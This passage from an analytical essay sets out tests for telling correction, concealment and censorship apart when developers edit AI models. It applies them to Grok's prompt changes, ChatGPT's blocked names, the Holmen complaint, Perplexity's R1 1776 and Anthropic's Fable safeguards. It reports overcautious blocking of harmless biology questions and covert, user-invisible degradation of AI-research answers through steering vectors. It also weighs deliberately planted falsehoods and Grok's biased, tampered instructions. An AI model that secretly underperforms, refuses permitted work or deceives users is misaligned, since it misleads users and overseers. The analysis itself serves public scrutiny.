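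By this definition, a government could correctly call knowledge of the massacre an information hazard to itself. Bostrom accepts that hazards can depend on the point of view. For example, a criminal faces one if the police learn where he is, even though other people may welcome that. The paper catalogues possible harms without weighing them against the benefits of information, so calling a fact an information hazard can't justify an edit.

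The harm test is based on how the information would cause harm. Someone who learns the pathogen step could make the pathogen and kill people who have never used the model. Learning of the massacre makes a reader think worse of the government and perhaps vote against it. When the only feared harm is that readers would think worse of someone in power, the edit looks like censorship, because a large part of the purpose of such information is to help people judge the powerful.

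Officials may not see the difference between protecting national security and protecting their own standing, since they can regard their standing as a matter of national security. Bostrom writes that the Vietnam and Afghan wars lasted longer because leaders feared that admitting defeat would damage their reputations.

Opinion can also lead to violence, though. Suppose a town is close to a riot and a user asks the religion of a man the police arrested that morning. A true answer could change what readers think of a group and lead people to burn houses. Withholding it for a week would be concealment. Private people are another exception, since a true story can ruin someone who has no power over anybody.

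Removing information that anyone could find in a library is weaker evidence of a pretext than critics of an edit may think. Pointing to one potent idea among many helps an attacker even when the idea is already public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

### Does the model admit that it is withholding something?

A model that withholds a fact can acknowledge the omission, stay silent about it or state something false. Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* arranges such conduct on a spectrum from candour through reticence and secrecy to deception and lying. A speaker who leaves out something irrelevant to the conversation is merely reticent. If a tourist asks about restaurants in a city where a massacre took place, a model that doesn't mention the massacre is reticent, but leaving it out of a history of the city is harder to excuse.

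Bok held that every lie needs a justification, but not every secret does. Mahon argues that secrets need one too, though a weaker one than lies. His view seems to fit AI models better. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Mahon discusses, argues that reticence between people is defensible because everyone knows the conventions. For example, nobody expects a stranger on a plane to volunteer their salary. Users of a chatbot don't know what its developer has decided to leave out, so they can easily take silence to mean that nothing happened.

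Under the candour test, openly refusing and giving a reason needs the least justification, staying silent needs more, and giving a false answer needs the most. Floridi imagines an open refusal in which ChatGPT declines to discuss the Spanish man's finances and explains that a court decision bars it from answering.

True sentences can deceive as well. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* describes a doctor who truthfully tells a patient that the test results will arrive tomorrow and cheerfully advises a good night's rest, despite having already seen early signs that the news is bad. A model that answered a question about the massacre with accurate details of that day's traffic disruption would deceive in much the same way.

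Disclosing a restriction doesn't prove that its purpose is innocent. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the country's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarch. The user could see the refusal, but it still blocked political criticism. The Board, an independent body that rules on content on Meta's platforms, also warns that a model's explanation of its own output is not reliable. A notice is more useful if the company writes it and ties it to a particular edit.

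A developer can have a decent motive for silence, because an open refusal shows an attacker where to look. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher* by Peter Wright, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Is the edit wider than its reason?

In the pathogen example, the company's reason covers only one laboratory step. If the edited model also stops describing an old outbreak that began with a leak from a state laboratory, the edit removes more than the reason justifies, and the extra removal protects the government. An assessor can apply the breadth test by asking questions that are less and less related to the stated danger and noting where the model starts to answer normally again.

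In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad apply a similar principle to privacy law. They argue that regulators should match the severity of a remedy to the seriousness of the harm, so one case might call for targeted unlearning and another for destroying the whole model.

An edit can accidentally change more answers than its stated reason requires, since editing methods such as ROME often disturb unrelated answers. But accidental damage should affect answers that share words or subjects with the edit, whichever government they concern. If the damage affects only answers about one government, an accident is a poor explanation. An edit made for an honest reason may also need to cover related answers, since a model may work out a missing step from the steps around it.

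A censor, meanwhile, can be very precise. Removing one general's name from one answer may be all that the general wants.

### Would the rule hold with the names swapped?

An assessor can swap the names or parties in a case and check whether the company's stated rule still applies. If it doesn't, the rule does not explain the edit. A rule against pathogen recipes passes this test because it applies to every country's pathogens.

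The Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent about countries that permit it. Models sometimes refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, deliberate restrictions or both. Changing the leader's name in a request can therefore discredit the reason a model gives for refusing, but it does not identify the actual cause.

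Factual claims need more care than flyers, because the evidence for two parties' claims may differ. In Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a project page, David Rozado and Philip Tetlock separate two things that audits of political bias often mix. Viewpoint preference (VP) is a tendency to describe some people or positions more favourably. Epistemic integrity (EI) covers accurate recall, consistent standards of evidence, fair accounts of opposing views and well-calibrated forecasts. They define ideological bias (IB) as:

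IB = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a preference of 0.6 scores 0.06 if its integrity is 0.9, and 0.30 if its integrity is only 0.5. The idea is that preferring round-Earth claims to flat-Earth ones is not bias, because the evidence supports the preference.

The formula seems too lenient for studying edits. When integrity is 1, bias is zero whatever the preference, so a company could make a model warmer towards one party and still get a perfect score, as long as it left every fact intact.

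Their "turnabout tests", which keep the evidence fixed and change only the political cues, are more useful here. In a 2026 update on Manifund, Rozado reports results for thirty models. When the models judged largely nonpolitical work, such as mathematical proofs or CVs, and only the politics of the person behind it varied, they leaned modestly to the left, and more capable models leaned less. When politics entered through the framing of the evidence, as with news articles or data on whether a policy worked, the lean was larger and did not shrink in the same way. Because a model can answer matched questions differently before anyone edits it, an assessor should run them on the versions from before and after the edit and compare the gaps.

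The identity of the person asking can also distort the result. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three standard political questionnaires and varied only who the asker claimed to be. Across 30,990 responses, the models' answers changed little when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, but moved eight times as far, to the right, when the asker claimed the opposite. A fair swap therefore keeps the asker's stated identity the same, or is repeated with several identities.

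A model can also treat all sides equally and still give bad information. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of models as sources on politics and elections in two countries, found that the models had more trouble with faithful reporting and uncertainty than with neutrality. And a rule that applies to every party can still favor one of them. If a company stops its model from mentioning any politician's corruption convictions, and only politicians in the governing party have any, the edit passes the swap test even though it hides what the governing party wanted hidden.

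### Could the company announce the policy?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general rule behind it, could not withstand being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* explains that Kant meant this test to apply to the rule, not to each action or the motives behind it. For example, the police can keep the date of a raid secret as long as they could say publicly that they conduct raids.

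A company can state on its website that it withholds working instructions for making pathogens and lose nothing by it. If it stated that it describes killings in whatever way the licensing official prefers, readers would stop believing the descriptions, which would defeat the policy's purpose.

Kant treated it as certain, without proof, that self-defeat counts against a policy. The encyclopedia favours the philosopher David Luban's suggestion that it counts only if whatever frustrates the policy rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Readers have such grounds for distrusting a history that an official dictated, but criminals have none for hiding from an announced raid.

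Whether a company can announce its policy without defeating it depends largely on how generally the policy is worded. Announcing "we delete the crack near the northern spillway" would reveal the hidden item, while "we comply with applicable law" could cover almost any edit. A workable standard is that the announcement should let users predict which kinds of question the policy affects without giving them the hidden item. Passing this test still proves little. Kant himself observed that a ruler with irresistible power can safely publish a threat to execute rebels, so a sufficiently strong despot could announce the censorship and continue it.

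Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held nearly the opposite view. He thought that secrecy can make an action right that would be wrong in the open, and that people should keep this doctrine itself fairly secret. A rule that works well when a few enlightened people apply it may do damage when everyone does. Perhaps this is sometimes true. But a company that followed Sidgwick would look just like a censor to the public, who would have no reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

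### Can anyone appeal, and does the edit expire?

Reasons for secrecy expire. Once engineers have repaired the dam, the location of the old crack is of no use to a saboteur, and an honest company should restore the model's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that freedom of information laws often delay disclosure, through declassification, or limit it to certain people, instead of refusing it permanently. A company that really fears sabotage can easily accept a review date and an outside judge, but both threaten someone who wants the minister's failure forgotten.

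People can't appeal an edit they don't know about. The Oversight Board recommends telling users when a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure has influenced an output, and naming the country and restriction involved.

The appeal test should take the subject of the edit into account. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen may stay dangerous for as long as people can catch the disease, so a permanent edit with periodic review is reasonable. A correction shouldn't expire, though the company should remain willing to revise it. Small companies may lack an appeals process simply because they never set one up. A government, meanwhile, can create an appeals board but fill it with its own officials.

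### Combining the tests

The tests do not carry equal weight, and adding up passes and failures would mislead. A single decision to keep an edit secret can cause it to fail on candour, publicity and appeal all at once. The following order avoids counting one fault three times:

1. Apply the truth test. If the old answer was false or outdated and the new one has better support, the edit is a correction.
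2. If the edit took away something true or arguable, write down the company's reason and trace the feared harm. Where the company has given no reason, use the most plausible innocent one.
3. Check whether this reason explains how wide the edit is and how the company treats matching cases. If it does, and the harm is real, class the edit as concealment. If it doesn't, and the discrepancy serves someone with power over the company, class it as censorship.
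4. Where doubt remains, use candour, publicity and appeal to decide who must prove the case. A company that disclosed its policy and accepted outside review has earned some benefit of the doubt.

Some edits will stay undetermined. Others are plain mistakes, such as a failed attempt at correction, and none of the three labels fits them.

International law has a shorter test for the related question of when a state may restrict information. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. Its third paragraph sets three conditions for restricting this freedom. A law must provide for the restriction (legality). The restriction must serve the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals (legitimate aim). It must also be necessary for that aim, which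 includes being proportionate to it (necessity).

The massacre edit fails the legality test because the official relied on a private threat about a licence instead of a law. It would still fail if the government passed a law requiring it. The Oversight Board notes that the UN Human Rights Committee interprets the Covenant as prohibiting laws that penalise criticism of the government. The Covenant binds states, but the Board also cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights even when a government's demands conflict with them.

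The harm test resembles Article 19(3)'s requirement of a legitimate aim, and the breadth test resembles its requirement of necessity. But Article 19(3) determines whether a restriction is permissible, not what its purpose is. A clumsy ban on all discussion of viruses would probably fail on necessity even if the people who imposed it cared only about safety. Article 19(3) also lists protecting reputation as a legitimate aim, whereas under the harm test it is a suspect reason for an edit. The two are easier to reconcile if protecting reputation mainly means protecting people from falsehood and private people from exposure, and does not shield officials from true accounts of what they did in office.

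### Contested science

Suppose a model tells pregnant women that experts disagree about whether a common medicine carries a small risk. The health ministry asks the company that released the model to make it say the medicine is safe, and the company agrees.

The assessor can apply the truth test without settling the science. If experts really are divided, the best-supported answer describes the division accurately. Replacing that description with one side's conclusion is not a correction, even if that side later turns out to be right. The assessor can also use a turnabout test, which checks whether the edited model applies a stricter standard to a study that finds a risk than to an equally good study that finds none.

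The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* offers another measure. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. This suits disputes about values. In a scientific dispute, it could reward a side for being stubborn, and Rozado and Tetlock's flat-Earth example shows why agreement between camps can't replace evidence.

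The ministry may have a decent motive. If it fears that frightened women will stop taking a medicine they need, the harm would come from what readers do with the information, so the edit could count as concealment. Even then, the edit goes much further than that fear justifies, because the model could describe the uncertainty and add that stopping suddenly is dangerous. If the ministry mainly wants to avoid admitting that its earlier advice was too confident, the edit is censorship.

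### A true but private fact

The harm test is most clearly wrong about Mario Costeja González, the Spanish man in the Google case. It suggests censorship because the harm lay in what readers would think of him. The swap test points away from censorship, provided that the company would make the same edit for any private person with an old debt. So does the question of power, since he could compel Google to act only through a court. Removing his finances from answers about him is concealment, as long as the edit doesn't affect general information about debt or the court case.

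Candour is awkward here because a user who is told that a court has barred discussion of this man's finances learns that there is something to find. Officials who handle freedom of information requests have faced the same problem. In American law, a reply that neither confirms nor denies that a document exists is called a Glomar response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such replies can pass Kant's test if the public can debate the grounds for them and someone checks that officials rely only on those grounds. A model could give the same answer about every private person's finances, whether or not it is withholding anything.

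An expiry date doesn't suit this edit, because an old debt usually becomes less relevant with time. But if the debtor ran for office, a journalist should be able to appeal the edit.

### An official secret that embarrasses a government

A single edit could combine the two dam cases. In this combined case, the crack is real, a saboteur could exploit it, and inspectors warned the minister about it three years ago. The government cites national security and asks a company to remove everything about the crack from a model.

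The breadth test mostly settles this case if the assessor considers the crack's exact location separately from the minister's failure to act on the warning. Removing the location is concealment because it would help a saboteur, while removing the minister's failure looks like censorship because voters could use that information. The government may reply that any mention of the warning would draw attackers to the dam. This isn't absurd, given what Bostrom writes about attention hazards, but the same reasoning should then apply to warnings about dams that the opposition built.

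An outsider may be unable to check any of this. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Do we have the right to know what's done in our name?* describes how the political theorist Rahul Sagar, as a student, researched India's decision to launch a nuclear programme. A senior official told him that everything he needed was in a folder, but that he could not see it. The official may well have been truthful, but a liar could have said the same thing. The practical remedy in the dam case is to let someone independent of the minister read the file, and to restore the answer once the dam is safe. If the government refuses both, the edit remains formally undetermined, and the government should bear the burden of proof.

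### False content planted for safety

A company might replace the pathogen step with a plausible falsehood instead of removing it. The edit's purpose makes it concealment, because the company fears what a reader could do with the real step, but it hides that step by deceiving the reader.

There is a reasonable case for having a model give a convincing false answer instead of refusing. A refusal confirms that the model may hold something valuable, and determined users sometimes get past refusals. A convincing error could delay an attacker by months. According to Mahon, moral philosophers commonly hold that lying is wrong unless something important outweighs or cancels the wrong, such as preventing significant harm to an innocent person. Stopping an epidemic would surely qualify. Kant, on Mahon's reading, would forbid the lie even then.

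However, a falsehood edited into a model deceives everyone who asks, unlike a lie told to one would-be murderer. A vaccine researcher or a safety inspector could act on the false step and cause an accident. The falsehood may also undermine the process of correction, because when a careful user reports the error, the company must either admit that it was deliberate or pretend that the wrong answer is right. An assessor who discovers a deliberate lie in a model also has good reason to wonder whether the company has planted others.

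The publicity test suggests a partial solution: a company could announce that its model may give deliberately false details about making pathogens, without stating which details are false. This might even prevent misuse better than secrecy, since attackers would have to doubt every answer on the subject, and honest researchers would know to look elsewhere. Planting falsehoods seems defensible only where an open refusal would fail to prevent grave harm, the company has announced the general practice, and an outside body holds a list of the false claims. Otherwise, a refusal protects the public with less harm to honest users.

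### Hidden intent and mixed motives

One objection to this procedure is that nobody can know why a company made an edit. Hundreds of people may have been involved, the decisive conversation may have happened by phone, and the official explanation may be false.

But an assessor can compare explanations without knowing the company's motives. If the company feared sabotage, it should have removed the locations of cracks in every dam, kept the political history and restored the answers after repairs. If it wanted to please the minister, the edit should cover only one dam and also remove the warning. An outsider can check many of these predictions by asking the model questions. A clever censor could imitate the honest pattern by applying the rule evenly, keeping it narrow and allowing appeals, but would then give up much of what censorship is for. The objection is strongest when the company makes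 a single edit to a single fact and has a plausible excuse, because there is no pattern to examine.

Another objection is that every edit serves several motives. This hardly matters for corrections, because evidence determines whether an edit is a correction. A company that fixes an error out of vanity has still corrected it. The assessor should only watch for a company that corrects errors that harm one party but leaves errors that harm the other, because its selection is biased even though each edit is a correction.

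When a claim is true, the company's motives do matter, and a useful test is whether it would have removed as much if nobody powerful had disliked the claim. If it would have removed the crack's location anyway, that edit is concealment, even though it also relieved the minister. If it would otherwise have kept the inspectors' warning, it removed the warning because of the minister's wishes, and that part of the edit is censorship. The hardest case is an edit the company made only because the danger and the minister's wishes both favored it. A fair rule is to class such an edit as concealment only if the danger by itself would justify everything the company removed.

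## Cases of changed and withheld answers

Real edits are harder to classify than hypothetical ones because the company that made the edit is often the only source for its reasons. Five cases from 2024 to 2026 have enough evidence to attempt a classification.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X. In February 2025 an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok's system prompt. VentureBeat reported that the prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Other people could check this because xAI let users review its system prompts.

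Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction existed. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, that the company removed it once people pointed it out, and that Musk was never involved. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Futurism's *Get Grokked* reported that the line was gone from the instructions.

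This edit fails the truth test because it made Grok discard sources for their conclusion, however good their evidence was. It is at least arguable that either man has spread misinformation. The only harm the instruction could prevent was to the reputations of the two very powerful people it named. Babuschkin's account leaves the motive open, since an employee could have wanted to please Musk without being ordered to. But the edit served the company's owner, and no innocent reason explains why it covered only him and the president, so it was censorship whether or not Musk knew about it.

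Another instruction from the same days makes the fault clearer. Grok had said that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, which Babuschkin called a "really terrible and bad failure". xAI then instructed it to answer questions about who deserves to die by saying that, as an AI, it isn't allowed to make that choice. This rule names nobody and applies to everyone equally. It withholds an opinion rather than a fact, and the user can see the refusal.

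The next change was much easier to notice. On 14 May 2025 the X account of a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered, then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that the chatbot kept returning to this subject for a few hours. Two days later, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or disclose how the change worked. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence.

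The May edit was not a correction, and xAI offered no safety reason for it. "Censorship" fits the effect, because the edit distorted the truth about violence in South Africa. The label fits the purpose only if whoever made the change acted for someone with power, in which case this was censorship by planting a falsehood. If an employee acted alone to push a private cause, it was sabotage, which none of the three labels covers. xAI has not said who made the change, so the case remains undetermined.

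Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people were murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same modification was responsible.

xAI promised several remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change, according to the statement that IT-Online reproduced. The company also promised extra checks before changes go live, measures to stop employees from altering the prompt without authorisation, and constant monitoring of Grok's answers. The Decoder confirmed that the prompts appeared on GitHub.

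These remedies were aimed at rogue employees and could not stop a change that xAI itself wanted. One such change followed within two months. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had changed Grok's instructions so that it assumed viewpoints from the media to be biased. Users complained that its answers had moved to the right, but their complaints can't establish a shift, since nobody had put matched questions to Grok before and after the change. As evidence on the other side, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out in May that Grok had often contradicted Musk's views on immigration and transgender issues.

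The July instruction is hard to classify. It names no person or party, so it passes the swap test as worded, and a developer could sincerely want a chatbot to stop repeating newspaper opinion as fact. But journalists do much of the reporting on powerful people, Musk included, and a rule that discounts the press without equally discounting official statements or posts on X would favour those people. A turnabout test could settle this by giving Grok the same claim and evidence, attributed once to a newspaper and once to a politician, and comparing how sceptically it responds.

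All of this evidence dates from 2025, so it does not show whether xAI still published every prompt change, or still checked them as promised, in 2026.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The first report appeared on Reddit on 26 November, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Anyone who typed the name got a message saying "I'm unable to produce a response", and the chat ended. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Users soon reported the same problem with the names David Faber, Brian Hood and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority.

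The details point to an output filter. Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, noted that ChatGPT sometimes began a reply and broke off mid-sentence, as if a separate program were reading the text as it appeared. The error also occurred when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, so the model could evidently still work out the name, but the filter blocked it. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would talk freely about "David de Rothschild", a member of the banking family, whose middle name is Mayer. The filter therefore seems to have matched an exact string of letters without changing what the model knew about any particular man.

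Many people suspected that de Rothschild had arranged the block. He told the *Guardian* that he had never asked for his name to be removed or had any contact with ChatGPT. On 3 December OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". Mind Matters quotes a TechCrunch report in which OpenAI confirmed that internal privacy tools had flagged the name, and said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. But Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"* reports that the block had nothing to do with the EU's data protection law or with personal requests. Both reports can be true if a tool built for privacy requests flagged the name without one.

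OpenAI repaired the "David Mayer" block, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still triggered the error and that the company would not explain why. Outsiders looked for a pattern in the blocked names. The work of both blocked law professors is cited in the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, but ChatGPT handled the names of other authors cited there normally. It also handled the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, normally.

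If OpenAI's account is right, the "David Mayer" block was a mistake and none of the three labels applies. The blocks on the other names were most likely concealment, meant to protect people's privacy or to protect OpenAI from lawsuits. This is an inference from the list, which included several people with a professional interest in privacy or internet law. If so, the concealment was badly designed, because a filter that matches a name stops ChatGPT from discussing everyone who shares it, and blocks a professor's published work along with any private or false detail. "There was an error generating a response" is also a poor notice, because it presents a deliberate block as a malfunction.

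Scorza's name deserves the most attention because he helped regulate companies like OpenAI. If the company blocked his name to please a regulator, the block would be censorship. It would be concealment if he used the same privacy procedure as any other citizen, though far too broad for someone who holds public office. Nothing in the reports shows that he misused his position.

Zoeller also warned that outsiders could abuse the filter. Someone who didn't want ChatGPT to summarise a document could presumably make the chat crash by putting a blocked name in the text, without involving the person who has that name.

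### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and attempting to murder the third, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. He had committed none of these crimes. But ChatGPT correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town (Euronews, 2025), which would make the story more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly.

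The Vienna-based privacy group noyb took up his case. Its *Complaint* (2025), dated 20 March and sent to the Norwegian data protection authority, accused OpenAI of breaking Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that Norway also applies. This article requires personal data to be accurate and requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them rectified, and Article 17 gives them a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company has processed it unlawfully.

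OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A lawyer for noyb, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, answered that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer saying it may not be true. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

noyb asked for two remedies: that OpenAI delete the defamatory output, and that it fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results about him. The difference matters because OpenAI could stop the murder story in several ways, and not all of them would correct it.

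The easiest option would be to add Holmen's name to the kind of filter that caught "David Mayer". This is arguably enough, because Holmen is harmed when other people read the story, and nobody will read it if nobody can get it out of ChatGPT. There may also be no specific place in the weights from which OpenAI could erase the story, since a model can invent a conviction by continuing a sentence plausibly, without having read the claim in any document.

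However, a filter on one product doesn't protect him in other products that use the same model, or when a user describes him without naming him. Most importantly, a blocked answer doesn't give the reader anything better supported than the old one. Someone who has already seen the murder story and asks again gets an error message, which they could take as a sign that there is something to hide.

Blocking is therefore not correction under the truth test. For the murder story, it is not concealment or censorship either, because the filter withholds only a falsehood. The law may be more favorable to OpenAI than this test, because Article 5(1)(d) accepts erasure as an alternative to rectification. A regulator would then have to decide whether a falsehood counts as erased if the model would still produce it without the filter.

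For a private person, a better option than a biography is a reply that ChatGPT has no reliable information about anyone of that name. This reply is a correction because it is accurate and replaces a false answer. If the model also withholds the true details about his children and home town, that part is concealment, done for the ordinary reason that strangers have no good reason to know them.

There is still no ruling. By 30 June 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had taken over as the lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending after 20 months, in about November 2026, and its log had no updates after June 2025.

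A different complaint gives some indication of what the Irish regulator may accept as a remedy. In a case about AI training data that the DPC (2026) treated as amicably resolved, the company gave the complainant the personal data they had requested, reported that their email address did not appear in its training data, and undertook to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. This filtering helps with future models but does not change the one already in use. The complaint was not about a false answer, so it is a weak guide to Holmen's.

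### R1 1776, a model retrained to undo censorship

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, in January 2025. On subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, the model often refused to answer or repeated the official position. On 18 February Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search service, published a retrained version called R1 1776. Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", according to eWeek.

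The censorship also interfered with ordinary work, because a model that won't discuss a Chinese invasion of Taiwan can't help someone who asks how one would affect the share price of Nvidia, the chip designer. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives this example.

Perplexity changed the model's weights through further training. According to *R1 1776*, an entry in There's AI For That's directory of AI products, the company identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors and collected some 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages. It then trained the model on answers to such prompts that included valid written reasoning. After training on final answers alone, a model like R1 could still reason its way back to a refusal, much as reasoning models return to old facts after a locate-and-edit change.

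Perplexity tested the result with more than 1,000 examples in many languages. According to its model card, *R1 1776*, human annotators and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also tested R1 1776 on mathematics and reasoning, and found that it had kept these abilities.

The model card calls the new answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but the test of evasion measures only whether answers are evasive or sanitised. A model that answered every question about Taiwan at length and with confidence, but always took the position of the US State Department, would get an excellent score. To test accuracy, the judges would have to compare each answer with independent evidence.

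Whether R1 1776 is a correction therefore depends on the question. Where R1 gave a false official account of a well-documented event and R1 1776 gives the documented one, the change passes the truth test. It also passes where R1 refused to answer and R1 1776 answers accurately, because the edit restores a true claim that was missing. On a disputed question such as Taiwan's legal status, which is partly a matter of political judgment, an edit that replaced Beijing's view with Washington's would swap one slant for another.

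All 300 topics concern one government, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because someone repairing a model that a government censored will naturally work on the subjects that government cares about. A critic could also object that the name 1776, the year of the American Declaration of Independence, hardly suggests neutrality, though eWeek explains it as a commitment to freedom of information. The swap test should look at the model's answers rather than the choice of topics. An assessor could ask R1 1776 matched questions about, for example, police violence in China and in the United States, and check whether it applies the same standard of evidence to both.

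Anyone with enough computing power can compare R1 1776 with the original model, because both sets of weights are public. This makes it the easiest of the five cases to check. Perplexity also announced the edit and gave its reason. Most of the edit is probably correction, but it is still unclear whether that holds for contested questions.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations that do biomedical or security work can apply for it through two verification programmes.

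The difference lies in classifiers that filter users' requests. When one flags a question to Fable, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5 in most applications. The user therefore gets an answer, but not the best one Anthropic's technology could give.

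The arrangement dates from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that models of this class could help malicious people cause serious harm in ways that a search engine could not, a reason that closely fits the definition of concealment. In one task, for example, the model predicted how a genetic change would affect the shell of a harmless virus. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

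Anthropic was also fairly candid about individual answers. The *System Card* (2026), its safety document for that launch, explains that a notice in Anthropic's apps shows the user which model has taken over the question. When programmers connect their own software to Fable, such a question is blocked by default, and they receive a category for the refusal.

At launch, Anthropic's safeguards were too broad. They blocked almost all questions about biology, including harmless ones such as how to interpret a lab result. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic said in its defence that its classifiers weren't yet precise, and that refining them first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

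If this excuse is true, the blocks should shrink as the classifiers improve, and they mostly did. In August Anthropic rewrote its rules for what content is allowed and retrained the biology classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85 percent fewer biology questions then went to the weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because of their possible use in weapons. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocked requests fell a further 55 percent in early tests of Fable 5.2, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong. But when the company restored Fable 5 after a suspension of access, a new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often, as Anthropic acknowledged.

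The biology and cybersecurity safeguards are concealment. This verdict is firmer than in any other case, though some doubts remain. The evidence of danger comes largely from Anthropic's own tests, which most outsiders can't repeat without access to the unrestricted model. The company also chooses who counts as a legitimate researcher. A fair swap test would compare its decisions on equally qualified laboratories in different countries, or on a partner and a rival.

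One safeguard in the June release used a classifier to flag requests about building advanced AI models, such as help with the infrastructure for training them. Fable still answered flagged requests, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* preserves the original wording, which lists modified prompts and steering vectors among the methods. Steering vectors are numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Anthropic stated that these interventions "will not be visible to the user" and estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

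Critics found the passage in the 319-page system card within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The company soon told *Fortune* that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June it had revised the system card to state that these requests, too, went openly to an Opus model. The card's changelog records the revision, but readers who want the original wording have to rely on people who quoted it.

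This hidden limit passed the publicity test but failed on candour. Anthropic had announced the general policy, so a careful reader could predict which kinds of question it affected, but nobody could tell whether a particular answer had been weakened. The limit's purpose is also harder to judge than in the biology case. Anthropic said it feared speeding up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. The rule did not bind Anthropic itself, and it would also have protected the company's commercial lead. This was not censorship, because Anthropic wasn't suppressing a claim that someone disliked. But it is still unclear, even now that the safeguard is visible, whether fear of harm alone would have led to the same rule.

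### How the edits came to light

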